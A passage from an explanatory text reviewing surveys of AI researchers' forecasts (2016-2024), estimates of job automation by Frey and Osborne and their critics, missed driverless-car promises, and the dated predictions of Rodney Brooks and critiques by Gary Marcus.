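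Walsh took this as mildly good news, because society might have more time to adapt than the public feared. He also wanted researchers to dampen expectations, since high expectations had contributed to earlier AI winters. But he did not ask whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, so his results are relevant to Müller and Bostrom's dates but not to their "one in three" chance of a bad outcome. A larger group of machine learning researchers had answered questions about both timing and outcomes in 2016.

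## Surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2019

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, the two leading conferences on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted answered, a response rate of 21%. The respondents did machine learning research, so their answers are closer to mainstream opinion in the field than those of the conference-goers Müller and Bostrom surveyed. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so some results come from far fewer than 352 people.

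### Two dates for the same machines

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

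Other respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast reached 50% only after 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for HLMI. Yet the two events are nearly the same, and full automation cannot come later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

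The earlier questions may explain much of this gap. Before estimating full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Walsh's list of 70 occupations may have had the same effect.

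The form of the question mattered too. A fixed-probability question supplies a probability and asks for a year, while a fixed-year question supplies a year and asks for a probability. Grace gave each form to a random half of the respondents. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers:

| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
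|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15, 40 and 100 | 1% in 10, 10% in 20, 30% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90 and 200 | 0% in 10, 0.01% in 20, 3% in 50 |

Half the respondents, chosen at random, were asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, and their median answer was in 40 years. The other half were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Since the halves were random, they should have held much the same opinions, and the second answer should have been about 50%. The gap was far larger when the questions also differed in whether they asked about tasks or jobs. For a date 20 years away, the median chance was 10% for machines that could do every task and 0.01%, a thousand times lower, for machines that could do every job.

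Nobody has established why the fixed-probability form produces earlier dates. It may be because the question presupposes that the chance will eventually reach 50%, while a fixed-year question lets a doubter keep giving low probabilities. Grace and colleagues had no evidence on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Scott Alexander, reviewing the results on Slate Star Codex, thought the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the date.

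Respondents disagreed widely about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Those with a first degree from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. Yet according to AI Impacts, more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing. Some were right, because their estimates were near the middle of the range. But given the 44-year gap between the two groups, many others must have assumed more agreement than there was.

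### What the 5% means

Grace also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately, so they don't all come from the same respondent.

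The 5% became the survey's best-known result. It was a median, whereas the figures from Müller and Bostrom's survey, 18% overall and 8% among the most-cited authors, were means. When researchers answered the same question in 2019, the median was 2% and the mean was 7%. Most of the apparent difference between the mainstream researchers in these surveys could therefore come from comparing a median with a mean.

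It is harder to judge how seriously to take the 5%. The 2016 survey used only one version of the question about outcomes, so it did not directly measure how much a different wording would have changed the answers. However, people whose estimates of the same machine's arrival differ by 20 percentage points depending on the form of the question are unlikely to have a precise estimate of what happens afterwards. Five per cent is also a round number that someone might choose to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts acknowledged that the figure could turn out to be a misuse of small probabilities.

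Grace has since repeated the survey with more questions about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that three differently worded questions in 2023 produced medians of 5% or 10%, which suggests that ordinary changes of wording change the figure little. The paper also cites a more worrying experiment by other researchers, in which members of the public gave much lower estimates of the risk from AI if they first saw the odds of some rare events. Answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, whereas more thought should have lowered the estimates if the 5% came only from careless use of small numbers.

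The figure is best read as evidence that many researchers would not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe when asked about it. Multiplying it by the world's population would be a mistake, as would treating the 2% in 2019 as proof that researchers had become less worried.

### Agreeing with Russell without changing plans

Another group of respondents read Stuart Russell's 2014 argument about objectives that leave out things people care about. Asked whether it pointed at an important problem, they answered:

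| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not real | 11% |
| Real, but unimportant | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Important | 34% |
| One of the field's most important | 5% |

By this measure, 70% of machine learning researchers thought the worry behind Bostrom's book was at least moderately important, less than two years after Ng had compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, while 28% thought it was equally valuable and about 8% thought it was more valuable. When asked about difficulty, 33% thought it was harder than other problems and 26% thought it was easier.

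Suspicion, as defined here, was common among researchers but concern was rare, which Alexander found strange. He estimated that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's argument. Multiplying these figures suggested that 14% believed powerful AI might arrive soon, undergo an intelligence explosion and be hostile, yet only 1.4% thought the problem "much more valuable" to work on than other problems. He compared them to people who agree that they should give their spare money to charity but don't.

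Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, admitted that the multiplication assumed the three beliefs were unrelated. His first number is also too high. The forecast of 10% within nine years comes from the averaged curve, which a few very confident people can raise. The median respondent to the fixed-year question gave HLMI a 1% chance within ten years. The 40% has a similar problem, since the median respondent said 10% when asked directly how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI.

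Someone who expects HLMI in 2080 and cannot see how to make progress on controlling it today can call the problem important and work on something else without hypocrisy. Ng had taken roughly this position. The survey had no question about why respondents thought the work less valuable, so we can't tell how many had such a reason and how many had never considered the question.

Many also thought other people's fears came from confusion. Of the 74 who described the most important misunderstanding behind concerns about AI, 18% wrote that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 15% mentioned the idea that AI will control or come into conflict with people.

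In the survey, 48% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more, and 12% said less. The survey defined this research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, with examples ranging from studying long-term existential risks to making algorithms easier to interpret. A respondent who cared only about faulty medical software could therefore also have asked for more. Only 167 people answered the question, but their answers were enough to refute the claim that real AI researchers had no interest in safety.

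### The 2019 questionnaire

Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors, led a new survey in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers her team contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Most had presented work at the same two conferences in 2018, and some had taken part in the 2016 survey.

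In 2019, 68% said that safety research should have more priority than it did. However, the survey now defined safety research as work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what its operator intends, which few engineers would object to, and its examples no longer included long-term existential risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that the new definition may have caused the rise. Grace's 2022 survey returned to the 2016 wording and also found 68%, so opinion had changed by 2022, but it remains unclear how much of that change had happened by 2019.

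Respondents also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Zhang and Dafoe had put similar questions to the American public in 2018. The average ratings were:

| Problem | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
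| Failure of critical AI systems | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Alignment with human values | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Support for people who lose jobs to automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
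| US–China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The public hardly distinguished between the thirteen problems, since its highest and lowest ratings were only 0.15 apart. The question, like the Eurobarometer statement about careful management, is easy to agree with, and the public agreed with it for all thirteen. Researchers distinguished more between the problems and ranked alignment tenth, although the item asked about AI systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", a description that could cover almost every other problem on the list. Respondents who wanted more safety research were probably thinking more of cars, courts and power grids than of superintelligence. The very low rating for US–China competition may partly be due to the question's wording, because a researcher might consider the rivalry dangerous without believing that technology companies could manage it.

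Many researchers were concerned about autonomous weapons. In the 2019 survey, 58% of respondents strongly opposed colleagues working on such weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took up the work. Saying this in a survey is easy, but in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on image analysis for the US military, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. Neither survey included a comparable question about the risk of losing control of AI.

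Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) published the forecasts separately in *Forecasting AI Progress*, based on 296 usable responses. New respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 when the same method is applied to the 2016 answers. The definitions differ here too. The 2019 standard was easier, requiring machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker, so the similar dates could conceal a small shift towards later expectations. The framing effect also reappeared, with fixed-probability questions shortening the predicted wait. The paper reports a 57% reduction, but its regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%.

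The survey also went back to the people who had answered in 2016, which avoids the problem of comparing different samples. This had apparently never been done before with forecasts of AI progress. After three years of rapid progress, the 49 who gave comparable answers had moved their date for a 50% chance of HLMI from 2062 to 2076, using the original definition both times. The shift is not statistically significant, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from those who answered the fixed-year questions.

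### What changed in the successor surveys

Grace repeated her survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that almost all of its questions were identical to those in the 2016 survey, whereas Zhang's team had reworded many of them, so Grace's surveys are better for measuring how opinions changed.

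The averaged date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but moved to 2047 in 2023. The corresponding date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023, still almost 70 years after HLMI. The 2023 respondents were the first to answer after ChatGPT's release. The wider choice of conferences does not explain the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.

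The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. Support for giving safety research more priority reached 70% in 2023, when 54% put Russell's problem in the top two categories of importance, up from 39% in 2016. Respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

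### Who answered, and who supplied the worry

Four out of five of the researchers whom Grace contacted in 2016 did not respond. Her team tried to avoid attracting people with strong views by leaving the subject out of the invitation, paying respondents and keeping the survey to about 12 minutes. They also compared respondents' public profiles with those of a random sample of non-respondents. The two groups came from similar regions, but respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less experience (8.6 years against 11.1). In 2019, respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

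Citations and seniority did not predict the dates people gave, so these differences should matter little for the forecasts. The comparison doesn't show whether people worried about AI were more likely to reply. But at least half of those who answered the question about outcomes gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have said zero, about one in ten of all the researchers contacted would still have given at least 5%, a minority but too many to call a fringe.

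A more serious objection is that the survey itself suggested extinction to respondents, because the questionnaire gave it as an example of an extremely bad outcome. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their team at University College London emailed the survey to almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed responses.

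Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Fewer mentioned hype (5.1%) or existential risk (3.4%). O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. They also criticised Grace's surveys for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and noted that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

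Grace defended her approach in October 2025. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misconceptions about the survey have led people to underestimate how robust and credible its methods are.

The strongest objection to the 3% figure is that the two surveys measured different things. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and misinformation a 95% chance can reasonably name misinformation as the greatest worry. Like Gallup's question about the most important problem, the open question records only each respondent's top concern. It is a good measure of concern but a poor measure of how likely respondents think an outcome is, while Grace's question about outcomes measures likelihood well and concern poorly.

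The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding them all to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. The main finding holds even with this broader count. Loss of control and extinction came up much less often than some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned. The low response rate of 7.6% is a reason for caution here too.

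The finding closely resembles the result of Pew's open-ended question to the American public in 2021. Few researchers put extinction first either, although they knew far more about the technology than the public did and by 2024 had heard years of argument about extinction.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Grace also gave respondents 32 specific tasks and asked when AI would be able to do them. They expected an even chance of success on 20 of these within ten years. Some of the forecasts can now be checked:

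| Task | Year of a 50% chance, as forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by January 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat top players in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Researchers in 2023 still placed it in the future |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2025 | Achieved by 2025 at the latest |
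| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Achieved in 2020 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Almost certainly achieved by 2026 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems without help | 2060 | Largely achieved by 2026 |

The respondents' forecasts were reasonably accurate for the first few years. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four completed tasks by January 2022. Two had been completed, which is within the margin of error. Tasks counted only if someone had publicly demonstrated them, so some that nobody had tried may also have been possible. The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined, and a different method moves the Atari forecast from 2025 to 2033. The worst early miss was Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Respondents had thought it the easiest task on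 the list, but the organisers of the game's annual contest suspected that deep learning did not suit it.

AI progress in programming roughly matched the researchers' forecasts. The task in the 2016 survey was to write code for something like sorting a list. By September 2025, OpenAI's system could solve all 12 problems at the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

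AI advanced in mathematics much faster than the 2016 respondents expected. They thought success in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, was about 34 years away. Grace and colleagues note that in July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

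The research task is harder to judge, because it required AI to work autonomously and choose its own theorems. But AI can clearly now prove theorems that top journals would publish, which respondents expected around 2060. Respondents who answered the fixed-year question gave each of the two mathematical tasks a 5% chance of being achieved by 2026. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and because a breakthrough in one of these tasks makes the other much more likely, the two forecasts are closer to one bad miss than two.

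In 2019, a new sample of researchers partly corrected the earlier forecasts, moving the one for the Putnam 29 years earlier and the one for publishable theorems 12 years earlier. The forecast for human-level machine intelligence still stayed around 2060, and individuals who expected the specific tasks sooner did not expect human-level machines sooner. Most respondents evidently did not base their forecasts of human-level machine intelligence on their forecasts for specific tasks. As late as 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

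In 2016, respondents asked about fixed years gave the full automation of their own job of AI research a 0% chance within ten years and a 1% chance within twenty. The ten-year forecast was correct, but the twenty-year one still has ten years to run, and there is little reason to rely on it after such large errors in the forecasts about mathematics.

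## Two forecasts and their critics: automated jobs and driverless cars

Two forecasts in the 2010s reached far more people than the surveys of machine learning researchers did. One was that machines would soon be able to do nearly half of American jobs, and the other was that cars would drive themselves by about 2020. Smith and Anderson (2017) found in *Automation in Everyday Life*, a Pew report, that by May 2017, 85% of American adults had heard of the idea that machines might do many human jobs, and 94% had heard of efforts to build driverless vehicles. Critics called both forecasts hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Enough time has passed to check both the forecasts and the criticisms.

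### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The figure for jobs comes from two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. They covered 702 occupations, which accounted for 97% of American jobs, and worked in five steps:

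1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They chose occupations they felt sure about, and gave 37 of them a 1, including cashiers and taxi drivers.
2. They described every occupation with nine numbers from the database, each for something that machines found hard. Three were about handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces), two about creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four about dealing with people (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
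3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gives an occupation a score, f, which is higher if its nine numbers resemble those of occupations labelled 1. It then turns the score into a probability, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 0.85 means 70%.
4. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the original 70.
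5. They added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 70%. These made up 47% of American employment in 2010. Another 19% fell between 30% and 70%, and 33% fell below 30%.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, had it predict them, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation that people had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong, because they were opinions about machines that mostly did not exist yet.

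Walsh's 2017 survey offers a rough check on those opinions because it covered the same 70 occupations. The AI researchers and roboticists he surveyed put about 30 occupations at risk, somewhat fewer than the Oxford group's 37.

The classifier's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. Its trainers had labelled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but it put the chance that the job could be automated at 94%. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the classifier right. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

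The 47% figure also depends on the cutoff Frey and Osborne chose. It includes all aircraft mechanics, whose occupation scored 71%, but no maids or housekeeping cleaners, whose occupation scored 69%.

### What the figure did not claim

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They considered only what was technically possible, not whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would allow automation, whether the public would accept it, or how many new jobs might appear. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

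Many reports left out these limits. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had replied to Bostrom in 2014, complained in 2017 about a MarketWatch story in which robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. The story seemed to say that the number of American grounds workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Frey and Osborne had estimated a 95% chance that machines could do landscaping and groundskeeping work. Since 5% of a million is 50,000, the journalist had probably misread this as a forecast that 95% of the workers would lose their jobs.

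In 2013 Osborne and Frey wrote that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support staff, in a first wave, and that occupations with a high probability of automation would probably be automated "relatively soon". They later protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had said nothing about the pace of automation. Journalists did exaggerate the study, but this protest goes too far, because the 2013 passages predicted job losses and suggested that many would come soon.

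### Why other economists found 9% and 14%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, whereas Frey and Osborne had counted whole occupations. Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to individual American workers in an international survey of adult skills. They estimated how the probability varied with what each person did at work, then used the result to give every worker a separate probability. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of automation of 70% or higher. The average share across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

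Bookkeeping shows why the figure fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, so all of them count towards the 47%. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, which are hard to automate. If working with people were enough to bring a job below the threshold, only that 24% would count. The actual calculation used many more characteristics, but it lowered the total in the same way. The contrast is even greater for retail salespeople, whose occupation had a probability of 92%, although only 4% of them worked without such contact.

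The other 76 clerks could still lose their jobs. Suppose each spends a fifth of the week talking to clients and the rest on accounts that a program could handle. No clerk's job is fully automatable, but if the amount of work stays the same, the firm could give all the conversations to one clerk in five and cut the other four. The 9% estimate covers only jobs that machines could take over almost entirely, so it leaves out jobs that employers could cut by automating part of the work.

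Osborne and Frey objected that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income in their model, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate came out safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' work varies enough to explain such a large gap, and pointed out that firms simplify work to suit machines. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied slightly with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors. The point about simplifying work is the strongest, because talking with customers protects a shop assistant's job only as long as customers go to the shop.

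Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, left out personal characteristics such as sex and income, so the objection to using them does not apply to their estimate. They also used finer occupational categories and stayed closer to the original list of tasks that are hard to automate. Across 32 countries, they found that 14% of jobs had a more than 70% chance of being automated, and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%.

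Journalists could therefore choose between two different totals from one study. IZA World of Labor's reassuringly titled *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) gave the 14% as 66 million workers. A more alarming press summary, quoted by the blog beSpacific, added the two groups together and reported that 210 million jobs were at risk. Neither number was an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs.

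The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared employment in 2012 and 2019, and found that it had grown by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. The estimates were therefore useful for ranking occupations, but there was no wave of unemployment over those seven years. The ranking also had large exceptions. For example, food preparation assistants, the group with the most jobs at high risk, had the second-fastest employment growth.

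The ranking has held up poorly. Frey and Osborne expected creative work to be among the last automated, and put the probability of automation at 4.7% for mathematicians, 3.8% for writers and 4.2% for software application developers. Mathematics, writing and programming were among the first things AI learned, while roofers (90%) and restaurant cooks (96%) still do most of their work by hand. Frey and Osborne were right that machines would spread beyond routine tasks, but partly wrong about which tasks would come next. The public did better on this point. In 2017, about half of Americans told Pew that within their lifetimes machines would probably do most of the work of software engineers.

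### Other people's jobs

That Pew survey is the fullest record of American fears about automation before ChatGPT. Smith and Anderson had 4,135 adults read a scenario in which robots and computers could do most of the jobs people do today. Of these adults, 77% found the scenario at least somewhat realistic and 72% were worried about it, although only 25% were very worried. A third were enthusiastic. Respondents answered separate questions about worry and enthusiasm, so at least 5% must have been both worried and enthusiastic. Three-quarters expected inequality to become much worse, and 85% wanted to limit machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy work.

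When Pew asked workers about their own jobs, 30% thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would do most of the work in their lifetimes, and 7% thought it very likely. Lashinsky (2017) reported the result under the headline *Robots Are Coming for Someone Else's Job, Americans Say*. Europeans had given a similar pair of answers in 2014.

This is a clear case of a suspicion that many people hold but few worry about. Someone who expects machines to replace claims processors, but not people in their own line of work, has reason to say so when asked but little reason to think about it otherwise.

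People may have exempted themselves for several reasons. Distance in time may have kept other fears about AI low, but it cannot explain this exemption, because Pew asked about the same period, respondents' lifetimes, for both their own jobs and other people's.

The answers may also need no special explanation. A teacher can worry about mass unemployment and inequality without expecting to lose their own job. The 30% figure is about three times the 9% that Arntz and colleagues estimated, so by that measure American workers were too pessimistic about their own jobs. But this only partly explains the answers, because large majorities expected machines to take over fast food work and insurance claims, and about half expected the same for legal clerks.

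Psychologists have often found that people think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others. This optimism alone does not explain workers' confidence about their jobs, since those in hospitality and retail reasonably saw more risk than those in education. Among workers who had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation, 57% expected machines to take over their work, compared with 28% of other workers. Their experience may have made them less optimistic, or their jobs may really have been easier to automate.

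Another explanation is that people know their own jobs in detail and other jobs mostly by name. A stranger may think bookkeeping is only working with figures, while a bookkeeper also thinks of calming anxious clients at tax time. Economists had the same disagreement. Frey and Osborne judged occupations from general descriptions, while Arntz and colleagues looked at what individual workers did and estimated a risk four-fifths lower. Optimism and this difference in knowledge probably both played a part, but separating them would require asking both bookkeepers and other people about bookkeeping, and Pew published no such comparison.

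Pew's results give less support to the idea that alarming news coverage caused the worry. The table compares people by how much they had heard about machines taking over jobs.

| | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the idea extremely realistic | 48% | 14% | 4% |
| Are enthusiastic | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| Are worried | 76% | 72% | 69% |

People who had heard a lot about the idea were much more likely to believe it and like it, but hardly more likely to worry about it. They may have followed the subject because they already liked technology, so the comparison does not prove that coverage had no effect. Still, 69% of people who had never heard of the idea were worried when Pew described it, so most of the worry did not depend on newspaper coverage.

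### Driverless by 2020

The promises about cars were more specific than the 47%, and came from people who were selling something.

| Who | When | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The trip did not take place |
| Ford | August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford postponed the service, and stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
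| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave almost all of them in 2021 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise missed the date and opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | There were none |

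By the end of 2020, only one public taxi service operated with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened it that October in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the streets are wide and it seldom rains. Tesla had begun to give selected customers software it called "Full Self-Driving", but they had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

One reason for the delay is that good driving depends mostly on handling rare events. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at random at rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^−rn. For this to fall to 5%, n must be about 3 ÷ r, which is 275 million miles. A hundred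 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A smooth demonstration is therefore almost no evidence that a car is this safe, although it looks like strong evidence to a passenger. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away.

The public was more cautious than the companies in its forecasts. In 2017, only 9% of Americans expected most vehicles to be driverless within ten years, and another 56% expected it to take between ten and fifty. Most would not have wanted to ride in a driverless car, and 87% wanted the law to require a person in the driver's seat who could take over. In addition, 81% expected people who drive for a living to lose jobs. Each missed date gave these people a reason to doubt the next claim about AI, whether it was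 a promise or a warning.

The technology missed its forecast dates but did not fail. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described sceptics as vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. The order applied only to Cruise, one of whose cars had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept operating, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and by the end of 2025 was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week across several American cities. In late 2026 driverless taxis are an ordinary sight in parts of some cities, but people still do nearly all other driving. The boosters were wrong by at least five years about when a useful service would exist, and by much more about how quickly it would replace human drivers.

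### Rodney Brooks and his dated forecasts

Brooks opened his 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, with the MarketWatch story about grounds workers. He noted that no robots were doing that work at the time and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of it. He then described seven mistakes that he thought produced such forecasts, three of which are especially relevant to jobs and cars.

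People confuse performance with competence, a point Brooks had already made in 2014 about programs that label pictures of cats. A person who can caption a photograph of a frisbee game also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies, so observers who assume the same of a program will overestimate it. People also assume that growth will continue at the same rate. The memory of an iPod costing about $400 doubled roughly every year from 2002 to 2007, and at that pace a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone that year held 256 gigabytes. And people forget how long it takes to replace equipment that still works, which is why Brooks expected cars and factories to change slowly even after the software was ready.

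On 1 January 2018 Brooks put dates on his predictions so that others could check them. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he did this because hype was leading the press and public to false conclusions about things they feared, such as the end of truck driving jobs, and things they wanted, such as safe roads. He has scored his predictions every January since, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what he nearly got wrong.

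Brooks's forecasts about cars were far better than Musk's or Ford's. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before the early 2020s, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day, and thought that expansion from there would be slow. But he also predicted that a service that could pick up and drop off people anywhere, even within a limited area, would not arrive before 2032. Waymo was offering very nearly that to the public in San Francisco by 2024, so by any ordinary reading he was about eight years too pessimistic. Brooks has stressed that such cars still rely on remote staff when they get stuck, which is true, but the staff advise the cars and do not drive them street by street.

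By mid-2026, nine of Brooks's dated forecasts about cars remained. Six are for dates between 2031 and 2045, and three are for events he does not expect in his lifetime. In *Five New Technology Predictions for the Next Decade*, Brooks names Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the companies that will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States or disappear.

Brooks did worse on AI in general. The Los Angeles Times reported that in January 2024 he told readers to prepare for another AI winter, which he said might be just around the corner. Nearly three years later it has not come, and AI systems have become far more capable. His mistake came from his argument that deployment is slow. That argument was sound for cars, which take decades to replace because they are expensive and last a long time, but much weaker for chatbots, because a company can send new software to hundreds of millions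 of people in a day.

### Gary Marcus on the limits of deep learning

The New York University psychologist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind the boom. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which he posted in January 2018, listed ten weaknesses. Among them, deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations, struggled with open-ended reasoning about language, and could not easily explain its answers. It also assumed a stable world, so people could not fully trust it in unfamiliar circumstances. Marcus thought the method might be approaching its limits. He wanted researchers to keep using it but combine it with older techniques that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also worried that disappointed expectations would bring on another AI winter.

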